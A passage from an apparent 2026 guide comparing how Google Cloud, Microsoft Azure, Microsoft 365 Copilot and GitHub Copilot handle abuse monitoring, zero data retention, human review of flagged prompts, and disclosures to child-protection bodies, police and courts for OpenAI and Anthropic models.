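| Claude Opus 5, Cyber Verification Program | Google stores all content for up to 30 days; staff may read it | Same |
| GPT Astra, default | Google stores all content for up to 30 days; staff may read it | Same |
| GPT Astra, project with ZDR | No abuse logs | No abuse logs |

### Getting ZDR for OpenAI's models

Google offers zero data retention (ZDR) for the OpenAI models in the Advanced AI category, one project at a time. The customer gives its Google account team the ID and number of each project, and the team submits the request to OpenAI. If OpenAI approves, Google changes the project's configuration, and the change reaches all of Google's servers within 24 hours. A banner on the model's page in the console confirms that ZDR is active, and the customer should wait for this banner before sending anything confidential.

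Google then processes requests without writing prompts, files or responses to disk. It may cache data in memory for up to 24 hours, and it still records metadata such as the length of each request. The customer no longer has to accept the addendum for that project. This may be one reason Google added the exception for written agreements in July.

A company that already has ZDR directly from OpenAI has to apply again for Google Cloud. Google doesn't give the reason, but it follows from who keeps the logs. OpenAI's approval stops OpenAI from writing content to its own abuse logs. On Google Cloud, Google keeps the logs in its own storage, and a setting in the customer's OpenAI account doesn't affect them. Setting the "store" parameter to false doesn't turn on ZDR either. A team that moves an application from OpenAI to Google Cloud without applying again would have 30 days of prompts in Google's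 logs.

OpenAI therefore decides whether Google may keep a customer's prompts, even though OpenAI doesn't run the logs. Google warns that approval isn't guaranteed, and it publishes no criteria for granting approval and no notice period for withdrawing it. For the Fable models, the customer needs Anthropic's approval instead.

ZDR may be especially important to customers outside the United States. Google's general rule is to store Advanced AI logs in the region or multi-region the customer selected, but its ZDR documentation says it keeps logs for OpenAI's models in the United States by default. Because the second statement is more specific, a European insurer should assume that a doctor's letter sent to GPT Astra would be stored in the United States unless Google confirms otherwise.

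### Whether Anthropic receives prompts sent to Fable 5

Google and Anthropic contradict each other about Fable 5. In setup instructions dated 27 October 2026, Google Cloud tells customers to turn on prompt and response sharing with Anthropic in each location where they use the model. It says Section F of Anthropic's terms, on Covered Models, requires this. The November abuse-monitoring page repeats the requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, Google said that while the setting is on, it shares the logged prompts and responses with Anthropic in real time and in tamper-proof form, so that Anthropic's trust and safety team can look for abuse.

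However, under the policy that took effect on 9 June, Anthropic told customers of Google's Agent Platform that "retained data stays in GCP" (Google Cloud). On 10 November, Anthropic still wrote that the data stays in the cloud provider's environment, and contrasted this with its direct API, where it handles the data itself. Google's sales page, which promotes Google-managed Claude, including Fable 5.1, for "in-boundary data processing", is closer to Anthropic's account.

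Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's reviewers or software examine the logs on Google's machines. Farris suggested the same explanation for the similar conflict at AWS in June. But neither Google nor Anthropic describes such an arrangement.

Anthropic's contract gives some support to Google's version. In an archived, undated copy of its service-specific terms, Anthropic says its technology gives it no access to customers' content on Bedrock or Vertex AI, but it makes an exception for Covered Models, whose data it may process under its own data processing agreement. So Anthropic had at least prepared to receive this content, though the terms don't prove that any was transferred.

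Later wording doesn't resolve the conflict. AWS dropped its sharing requirement in September, but Google hasn't announced a similar change. The passage on sharing in Google's abuse-monitoring page names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and has barely changed since August, so it could be out of date. The 9 November release note for Fable 5.2 didn't mention sharing, but Google had repeated the requirement in its October instructions. If the requirement still exists, it is unclear whether it applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

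Google's addendum limits storage to 30 days, but Anthropic's general rule allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years. If Anthropic receives its own copy of the doctor's letter, the longer limit may apply. The insurer would then also need to account for Anthropic in its privacy records, even though it chose the Google-managed version so that Google would be the data processor.

A customer can look up the sharing setting for each location and turn it off. Google doesn't document what happens to Fable requests once sharing is off, but a harmless test prompt would show whether the model still runs. Even if it does, the contract may require sharing, so the customer should ask both companies to state in writing whether it does.

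Google blocks sharing by default from projects that use VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that puts a security boundary around a project. Customers can't make an exception themselves and have to file a support case. If sharing is compulsory, these customers can't use Fable 5 until Google's support staff lift the block.

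## Terms for models bought through Microsoft

When a prompt sent through a Microsoft product is flagged, the person who reads it may work for Microsoft or for Anthropic, and the product's name rarely shows which. Microsoft employees do any human review for the models Microsoft runs itself, including OpenAI's models on Azure. Anthropic does it for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, even when Claude runs on Microsoft's hardware. In Microsoft 365 Copilot and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, the terms can change when a customer's employee switches models.

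### Models that Microsoft runs itself

Azure Direct Models are the models Microsoft runs and sells directly, including OpenAI's models on Azure. In its data terms for them, last revised on 3 October 2025, Microsoft promises that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts, outputs or training data. Azure's copies of OpenAI's models don't interact with any service OpenAI operates. A company with an exemption from OpenAI therefore still needs one from Microsoft.

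Microsoft checks this traffic using the steps in the detection section, and may send only a sample of the suspicious content to its AI reviewer. In the first hypothetical case, classifiers flagged 10,940 of a million requests. If Microsoft sent all of them to the AI reviewer and the results were inconclusive for one in twenty, employees would read about 550. Microsoft doesn't publish what share of flagged requests it sends to the AI reviewer or what share of the results are inconclusive.

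Microsoft's terms are less clear about how much it stores. Automated review involves no storage, but a separate data store holds prompts and outputs for human review. Under the terms, reviewers may open only flagged content and content that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, but the terms don't clearly limit what Microsoft may put in the store. A pattern usually becomes visible only after several requests, so Microsoft would have to save the early, innocent-looking ones in advance for a reviewer to read them later. This suggests that the store may hold more than flagged prompts.

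The terms also give no time limit for storage. People often cite 30 days. In *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, Lesson (2026) asked how to keep personal data from property appraisals out of Azure's logs. A Microsoft support worker replied in January 2026 that Azure retained prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default, for abuse monitoring, debugging and reliability. The reply also fits the broader reading of what Microsoft stores. But it is weak evidence for either the 30-day limit or that reading, because the support worker overlooked Microsoft's main exemption, which a volunteer moderator pointed out two days later.

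Microsoft is much clearer about where it stores data. It keeps the abuse-monitoring copy in the Azure geography where the customer set up its Foundry resource (the container for a customer's models and settings). This holds even for a "Global" deployment, which lets Microsoft process requests wherever it runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS instead stores content in the Region that processed it. If the insurer from the earlier sections used a Global deployment from Germany, a machine in the United States might process the doctor's letter, but Microsoft would keep any copy for reviewers in the geography the insurer chose.

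Reviewers retrieve content by querying individual request IDs, and Microsoft separates the stored data by customer resource. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (EEA), Microsoft commits to using reviewers who are its own employees and are located in the EEA. This commitment depends on where the customer deploys the model, not where the customer is based. A London insurer would get reviewers in the EEA for a deployment in Ireland but has no such commitment for one in the UK, which is outside the EEA.

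### Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring

Customers apply to Microsoft for its exemption, although it has the same name as one of OpenAI's. Microsoft's undated access rules limit applications to customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. Applicants must also meet requirements that the rules don't specify. A small medical practice that buys Azure with a credit card probably can't apply, even if its data is very sensitive.

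Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, and its employees stop reviewing them. Software, including AI models, may still check each prompt and output as it passes through. If these checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again, to reduce the risk of future throttling or suspension.

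This formally gives customers more say than they have at OpenAI, which can exclude a model from an exemption by giving written notice. But a business that depends on the model may find it hard to refuse Microsoft's request, and the terms don't specify how long it would have to decide.

Customers can check whether the exemption is active by opening the overview page of their Foundry resource in the Azure portal and selecting "JSON view", which shows the resource's settings as plain text. If storage for abuse monitoring is off, the list of capabilities contains an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". If storage is on, the entry is missing, so an audit script that looks for the value "true" would never detect that storage is on.

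The ContentLogging setting doesn't show whether Azure features store data. Azure's version of the Responses API saves message history, and customers can also store files, training data and past outputs. Microsoft keeps this data in the customer's own Azure environment, in the same geography as the resource, and the customer can delete it at any time. The insurer could have ContentLogging set to "false" and still have years of doctors' letters in saved conversations.

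An exemption may also not cover features in preview, which are early versions Microsoft hasn't fully released. Under its supplemental terms for previews, Microsoft may store content to prevent abuse, and employees may read whatever triggers its automated systems, unless the preview's documentation rules this out. A customer with an exemption should read that documentation before sending confidential text to a preview.

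### Whether the newest OpenAI models have stricter rules

Microsoft warns in its current abuse-monitoring documentation that some advanced models "may have more stringent criteria for turning off abuse monitoring." The mid-2025 version had no such sentence. Neither the current documentation nor the access rules name the models or the criteria.

Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access programme and then to all Foundry customers. Its post *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September and updated on 14 September, covers identity checks, encryption and content filters but mentions no special rule on abuse monitoring. There is therefore no published evidence that Microsoft stores more of Astra's traffic than it does for other models. Google Cloud, by contrast, logs all Astra traffic for up to 30 days by default.

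The warning, however, is about who can turn monitoring off. The documentation doesn't make clear whether a bank's existing exemption covers Astra. ContentLogging may not show this either, because it describes a whole resource, not a single model. The bank would need a written answer from its account team.

At Astra's general release, Microsoft offered only Global and US deployments of the model, so European customers could not keep processing in Europe. Under the general terms, the abuse-monitoring copy would still stay in the customer's chosen geography.

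### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft lists Claude in the same Foundry catalogue as the models it runs itself, but Anthropic operates Claude and is the data processor. The marketing can obscure this. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Claude "runs in your Azure environment" and, two sentences later, that Anthropic runs the model.

Customers choose between two hosting options. The comparison below comes from Anthropic's documentation, in a version that lists Claude Fable 5.2 and so dates from 9 November 2026 or later:

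| | Hosted on Azure | Hosted on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models available | 7, all from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families | All 18 in Foundry, including every Fable and Mythos model |
| Where the model may run | Worldwide, or only in the United States | Worldwide |
| Where Anthropic keeps flagged text | Azure | Presumably its own infrastructure |
| Whose reviewers may read it | Anthropic's | Anthropic's |

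Flagged content can therefore reach Anthropic's reviewers under both options, so hosting on Azure doesn't help a customer that objects to Anthropic's staff reading the text. It may help with rules about data location, because it changes where the text is stored.

In July 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* concluded that flagged data could leave the Azure boundary even under the Azure-hosted option, because Microsoft says automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's trust and safety team. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the text is stored on Azure. Both could be right if Anthropic's reviewers open the text from computers outside Azure. Microsoft promises that people in Europe will review European customers' text, but Anthropic's documentation includes no such promise.

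The hosting choice is also easy to miss. Engineers make it in a Foundry menu labelled "Model version", and the default settings select Azure hosting for any model that offers both options. Fable and Mythos models offer no choice, and customers can't use Azure storage for them. These models also require the most storage, under a 30-day rule that Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied to every platform.

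Azure hosting avoids some data storage because it doesn't support Anthropic's file storage or code execution, both of which can retain data. Foundry rejects requests that use either feature.

### How long Anthropic keeps text from Foundry

In April, Meyer asked Microsoft what Anthropic retained. A support worker replied that the public documentation didn't specify what data Anthropic kept or for how long. The worker added that commercial agreements between the two companies might contain unpublished provisions, and that customers shouldn't assume Anthropic kept nothing.

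Anthropic is the data processor, so its general commercial terms cover most of what is left unspecified. Unless Anthropic confirms a shorter period in writing, a Foundry customer should plan for Anthropic to keep text for the usual 30 days, or two years if it is flagged.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is also available. Microsoft said in its late June 2026 announcement of Azure hosting that under ZDR, Anthropic doesn't retain prompts and outputs after the request is complete. This description omits Anthropic's exception for flagged content, so a buyer who read only the announcement would expect no stored copy of a flagged prompt, but Anthropic might keep one.

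Under a version of its Claude privacy terms from before Claude was hosted on Azure, Microsoft also shares a customer's contact and transaction details with Anthropic, including how much the customer uses Claude, so that Anthropic can contact them about the model. These details could help Anthropic with sales as much as with investigating abuse.

In July, European customers complained about Foundry's lack of a European data zone for Claude, which meant that a deployment with a Swedish address could still process prompts in the United States. Anthropic's November documentation still lists only worldwide and US options. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user whose client, a big Dutch bank, didn't allow Claude in Foundry for this reason.

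### Claude and GPT inside Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft, not the customer, sets up the models in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A model's developer may be a subprocessor, which works under Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, or an independent processor, which handles data under its own terms and outside Microsoft's safeguards, according to Microsoft's overview of the two legal roles.

Anthropic has moved between these roles. In 2025, customers could opt in to Claude under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft replaced that arrangement on 7 January 2026, when Anthropic became a subprocessor, and retired the old independent-processor setting on 1 May. Fable 5 launched less than six weeks later, and its storage requirement meant that Microsoft needed the independent role again.

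It created a category called "Preview models with Data Retention". For these models, Microsoft specified in June 2026, Anthropic stores customer data as an independent processor, under its own commercial terms and data protection addendum. They are off by default everywhere, including in regions where other Claude models are on. The current terms for the main groups of models are:

| Models in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Developer's role | Whose data terms apply | Default setting |
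|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models run by Microsoft | None | Microsoft's | On |
| OpenAI models run by OpenAI | Subprocessor | Microsoft's | On for eligible customers since 24 July 2026 |
| Most Claude models | Subprocessor | Microsoft's | On for most commercial customers, but off in the EU, EFTA countries and the UK (early 2026 terms) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Independent processor | Anthropic's | Off |

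In its guide to these models, Microsoft explains that the "preview" label describes how finished a model is, not how it handles data. Microsoft hosts some preview models itself, and their data never leaves the company. With a model that requires retention, "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed", possibly outside the customer's region. Microsoft advises customers to use preview models only for testing. It also limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the storage rule, as PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

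When an administrator turns on Fable 5 in Copilot Cowork, a Copilot feature then in an opt-in preview programme, users see a warning that the model provider retains their prompts and responses, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. The administrator can also restrict the model to certain people, so the insurer could give Fable 5 to its analysts but not its claims handlers.

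With Anthropic as a subprocessor, customers get a familiar contract but little detail about how flagged prompts are handled. In early 2026, Microsoft described its oversight of Anthropic in general terms and noted that Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. It didn't say whether Anthropic could store a flagged prompt, for how long, or whose employees would read it. Customers would have to ask Microsoft, because their contract is with Microsoft.

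OpenAI may now receive some Copilot prompts, which may surprise the many customers who know that it doesn't receive prompts sent to its models on Azure. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) announced that OpenAI would run some Copilot models itself, starting with GPT-5.6. Microsoft turned this on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". Berry (2026) noted in August that Microsoft-run models were still the default for Copilot, so not every prompt goes to OpenAI.

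Some administrators may not know which rule applied to them, because Microsoft sent two different notices. Jain (2026) points out in *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* that one described automatic activation and the other required customers to opt in. Jain thinks each notice went to a different group of customers. This seems plausible, but checking the setting is safer than relying on either notice. Jain also reports that OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR), subject to its usual limits, for the interface Microsoft uses in Copilot. If so, flagging text sent through that interface would normally lead to less storage than flagging text sent to Claude.

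### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, may run its Claude models at AWS, Google Cloud or Anthropic, and a programmer can't tell from the model's name which company handles a given request. In documentation from before September 2026, GitHub said it had a ZDR agreement with Anthropic for generally available features. The agreement didn't cover some test features, including one that helps Claude search for tools. GitHub also had a ZDR agreement with OpenAI. It runs its own filters for harmful content on Claude's prompts and outputs.

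Fable 5 was an exception from the start. On 9 June, GitHub (2026) told customers that Anthropic kept the model's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and then deleted them. GitHub didn't mention in that notice that Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years. On Business and Enterprise plans, the model stays off until an administrator enables it.

GitHub relaxed the rule when it added Fable 5.1 on 1 September. GitHub (2026) said eligible enterprises could use both Fable models with ZDR until the end of 2026 and would then need Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A company has to ask its GitHub account team whether it qualifies, because GitHub's support staff can't decide. Once the company is approved, its administrator must turn the models on. GitHub then sends the company's requests to servers set up for ZDR.

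According to GitHub's September announcement, this exemption ends on 31 December. Anthropic's November terms let eligible customers keep ZDR until EFS is ready, with no fixed date, and Anthropic may have extended that arrangement to GitHub's customers too. A company that relies on the exemption and hasn't had confirmation of an extension should be ready to turn the Fable models off in January, or its source code could end up in Anthropic's 30-day storage.

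### One flagged letter under each arrangement

Suppose the German insurer receives a doctor's letter about a farmer who swallowed pesticide, and a classifier mistakes the letter for a request about chemical weapons.

If the claims software uses an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft may first check the letter with an AI model, which would probably clear it without storing a copy for that check. If the automated check is inconclusive, a Microsoft employee in the EEA can open a stored copy of the letter by its request ID. Microsoft keeps that copy in the insurer's chosen geography, perhaps for 30 days, and doesn't share it with OpenAI. With modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft runs only the automated check.

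If the software uses Claude Opus 5.5 in Foundry, hosted on Azure, the flag comes from Anthropic's safety systems. The letter may already have left Europe for processing. Anthropic can keep the letter on Azure for up to two years, even if the insurer has zero data retention (ZDR), and can have its own staff read it. The classifier's score goes to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. If the software had used Fable 5.2 without an exemption, Anthropic would have stored the letter for at least 30 days, whether or not a classifier flagged it.

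A claims handler might instead paste the letter into Microsoft 365 Copilot. Because the insurer is in the EU, the handler can use Claude in Copilot only if an administrator has turned it on. With most Claude models, Anthropic acts as Microsoft's subprocessor, and the insurer would have to ask Microsoft what happened to the flagged copy. If the handler picks Fable 5, Anthropic's terms apply, including the two-year limit, and the insurer has to ask Anthropic instead. The same would apply if a programmer pasted the letter into GitHub Copilot as test data and chose Fable without an exemption.

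## When flagged content goes to police, courts, child-protection bodies or other companies

Most flagged content stays with the provider and its suppliers. Zero data retention (ZDR) greatly limits what a provider can share further, because it can't hand over text it didn't keep. The clearest exception is an image that looks like child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI and AWS may keep and report whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic's ZDR gives less protection against any of these disclosures because it doesn't cover flagged prompts.

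| Who receives the content | What triggers it | Whether ZDR prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A US child-protection centre | The provider finds apparent child sexual abuse material | Not for images |
| Police, on the provider's initiative | A reviewer sees a serious threat to someone's safety | Largely at OpenAI; less reliably at Anthropic |
| Police or another government body, on request | A warrant, another legal order or an emergency | Only for content the provider hasn't stored |
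| The parties to a lawsuit | A subpoena or court order | Only for content the provider hasn't stored |
| Other technology companies | The provider finds organised misuse | Not for account details or classifier results |

Resellers have also passed content to developers under their contracts, as AWS's terms required for some Claude models in mid-2026.

### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a non-profit, receives the reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad. Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. In 2024, Congress extended the duty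 to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, both of which can happen entirely in text.

The provider must send its own contact details and the facts it knows. It may add other details, such as the user's email or IP address, the user's location, the time of the upload, the image, and the whole communication that contained it. A report about an AI request could therefore include the full prompt as well as the picture.

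After reporting, the provider must preserve what it sent for a year. Before May 2024, the period was 90 days. It must also preserve other files it can reasonably access that may give context. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The limits are lower for smaller providers.

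The same law doesn't require providers to scan for this material, but OpenAI and AWS choose to. They need an exception to zero data retention (ZDR) because a person normally has to look at the image to confirm what the classifier found.

OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If the classifier detects possible abuse material, the image "will be retained for manual review", even under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Private Retention. AWS, by contrast, says only that it "may" block the request, store and review the flagged input or output, and report it to NCMEC "or a relevant authority", according to its autumn 2026 Bedrock documentation. The AWS exception explicitly covers model-generated images, whereas OpenAI's covers uploads. AWS also promises to review the content only to determine whether it is abuse material, a limit missing from OpenAI's passage.

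AWS probably has less discretion over reporting than the "may" in its terms suggests, because US law requires a report once an employee has confirmed that an image shows child sexual abuse.

Neither company specifies how long it keeps a flagged image that turns out not to be abuse material. Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections handles a claim for a child's burns, and its software sends OpenAI the hospital's photographs. If the classifier mistakes one for abuse material, an OpenAI reviewer may look at it even though the insurer has ZDR. The insurer can't tell from the terms when OpenAI would delete the photograph, or whether anyone would tell the insurer about the review. Hospitals and child-protection charities face the same problem more often. The safest approach is to remove such photographs before sending the file, if the task doesn't require them.

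OpenAI's exception doesn't cover text. If someone tries to entice a child in writing while ZDR is on, OpenAI is therefore unlikely to learn enough to have a duty to report it. The customer may still have a duty to report.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, about 21,000 a month. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 in the same period. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known abuse images. These reports are much less likely to be mistaken than the 2,018 that began with a classifier flagging a new image. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child.

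OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic and sells image generation, so its higher total doesn't show that its customers behave worse. Neither company separates business customers from consumers in these totals, and Anthropic describes its detection only for services it sells directly. A business therefore can't use the figures to estimate the chance that its use will lead to a report, let alone a mistaken one.

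### When a provider contacts the police itself

Providers have no comparable general duty to report threats of violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article, notes that US and Canadian law allow a company to give personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it to. Each provider therefore sets its own threshold for reporting threats.

OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police came under scrutiny after an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations and some had recommended contacting the police, but the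 company's leaders decided against it.

In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. The company has since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the suspect's account under the new criteria. The suspect had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

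According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages. They escalate a small number of serious cases for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. For suicide and self-harm, the policy instead describes crisis resources and, in some cases, messages to parents.

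From July to September 2026, OpenAI contacted law-enforcement agencies about users more than 200 times, but it didn't say how many of these referrals led to arrests or how many proved mistaken (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing either number.

In one case that OpenAI cited, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Replies can change how a message reads, for example by showing that the user was writing a story.

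Anthropic also contacts the police. In autumn 2026, its software flagged the chats of a Florida woman who reportedly used Claude as a kind of diary and had allegedly described a plan to attack a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company decided the threat was credible and informed the local police, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a second referral within six weeks, over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for either case. Brinsa runs a consultancy and is a critic of chatbots, but the complaint seems fair, because customers can read OpenAI's standard and disagree with it, which is harder to do with Anthropic's.

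Referrals remain rare compared with other penalties. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of its decisions, and the company reversed 42,000, or about 11%. Unlike a mistaken ban, a mistaken referral can't be undone once the police have read the conversation.

### Whether businesses are treated differently

OpenAI's April policy is about ChatGPT and doesn't explain how it applies to the API. In practice, whether OpenAI can refer a threat sent through the API depends mainly on whether it has stored the text. On default terms, OpenAI keeps API logs for 30 days, and staff could presumably refer a threat they found there. Under OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR), a reviewer would have no text to read. ZDR protects Anthropic customers less, because the threat itself may trigger the flag that lets Anthropic keep the prompt.

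Business prompts, unlike a consumer's diary, also often contain other people's words. Suppose an angry policyholder writes to an insurer threatening to burn down its office, and the claims software asks a model to summarise the letter. The classifier may correctly detect a threat, but the account holder is the target. A reviewer who reads the standing instructions as well as the letter would probably see this. Even then, the provider usually knows only which company sent the request, so it would have to ask the insurer who wrote the letter or give the police the insurer's name. Businesses that handle many threats, such as law firms and psychiatric clinics, should give the provider a named contact to call.

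### Requests from police and governments

More often, disclosure starts with a request from the authorities. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or similar document before it gives US authorities account details, and a warrant or equivalent before it gives them prompts and outputs. It makes an exception if it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Irish legal process applies to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, who get their service from OpenAI's Irish company. Under this policy, in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone.

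Anthropic has a similar emergency exception and also promises notice in most cases. It adds that an agency seeking a customer's data should ask that customer first where possible. If the police wanted the doctor's letter, the insurer's lawyers could then object before Anthropic produced anything. OpenAI's policy doesn't state this preference. The large cloud companies have long made similar commitments to their business customers.

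The numbers are small but rising quickly at OpenAI. In the table, brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the company reports it:

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
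| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 requests of all three types in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for 83% of content requests but only one of ten emergency requests, so an official's claim of urgency doesn't seem to be enough to obtain data. OpenAI's 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 exceed the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months, so police may now be more likely to get a conversation because the company volunteered it than because an officer obtained a warrant.

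These figures leave out some secret demands. Anthropic reports US national security requests separately, after a one-year delay and only in broad ranges. The range for 2024 was 0 to 99, so the company may have received none.

Police can also ask a provider to preserve data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI will hold existing records for 90 days and extend this once for another 90. A prompt due for deletion after 30 days could therefore be kept for about seven months if the request arrived just before then. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

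A warrant sent to OpenAI about a ZDR customer would mostly produce account details and metadata. It could also produce anything the customer had stored through a feature that ZDR doesn't cover. Private Retention gives less protection, because OpenAI holds the content and its staff may read it if the law requires.

### The New York Times preservation order

A copyright lawsuit, not an abuse flag, caused the biggest known disruption to an AI provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might contain it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a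 privacy law required it.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. If the insurer had used the API on default terms, OpenAI would have had to keep an answer from mid-April that was due for deletion in mid-May, even though the insurer wasn't a party to the lawsuit and its insurance claims had no connection to newspaper articles.

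OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. After the parties reached an agreement, Wang signed an order on 9 October 2025 that ended the obligation to keep new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

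The dispute moved from storage to disclosure in November 2025, when Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give it to the publishers' lawyers. Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, so business and API customers weren't affected. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the text.

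A provider that tells business customers it deletes data after 30 days may have to keep it longer if a court intervenes. ZDR protected customers better because OpenAI had no logs of that traffic to preserve. The case didn't settle whether a court could order a provider to start recording traffic it never stores, which would be a much more drastic step.

Civil lawsuits can also lead to demands for a customer's data. OpenAI (2026) answers valid civil requests as far as the law permits and notifies users before disclosure where it can. But in a dispute between an insurer and a policyholder, the policyholder's lawyers would normally ask the insurer itself for its records. If the insurer keeps its own prompt logs, it would probably have to search them.

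### What AI companies tell one another

Providers also share information about misuse with other companies. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that it shares "insights with partners" where appropriate. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it coordinates with other companies that offer Claude on their platforms to monitor and act on violations there.

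The most useful material to share with other companies is usually technical. A web address, an IP address or the fingerprint of a malicious file can help another company find the same attacker without anyone sharing a prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In child protection, companies exchange account identifiers and image fingerprints through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, argues that this work requires coordination between organisations and links to Lantern in support.

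Public threat reports include what offenders asked the model to do as well as technical details. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) names a supposed Israeli think tank that the operators of banned ChatGPT accounts had promoted, and describes its copied academic work and its "sovereignty" index. Few people would object to disclosing this much about a propaganda campaign. Stolen API keys are a harder case, because an investigator has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's before sharing anything.

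Providers are legally allowed to share more than they usually do. OpenAI's privacy policy, as captured on 10 March 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Government Authority Data Disclosure*, lets the company share personal data, including information about how a person used the service, with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties" in compliance with the law. That policy is for individual users, while a business's prompts fall under its own contract and data processing agreement. The agreement may barely cover classifier results and account details, so a business that wants to know whether a mistaken flag could follow it to another provider should ask about those records specifically.

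## Why banks, hospitals, law firms and other regulated companies object

A regulated company may give several reasons why it "cannot" let an AI provider keep its prompts. Sometimes the law forbids the transfer. For example, a court order may bar a law firm from showing the other side's documents to anyone the order doesn't name. More often, the law allows the transfer once the company meets a condition, such as signing a particular contract. In other cases, no law prevents the transfer, but a client's contract or the company's own policy does.

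Who can remove the obstacle depends on which of these applies. A company can't negotiate its way out of a legal ban, but its lawyers can often meet a condition, and it can change its own policy whenever it likes. Most objections to the 2026 terms concern unmet conditions or private rules.

### American health records

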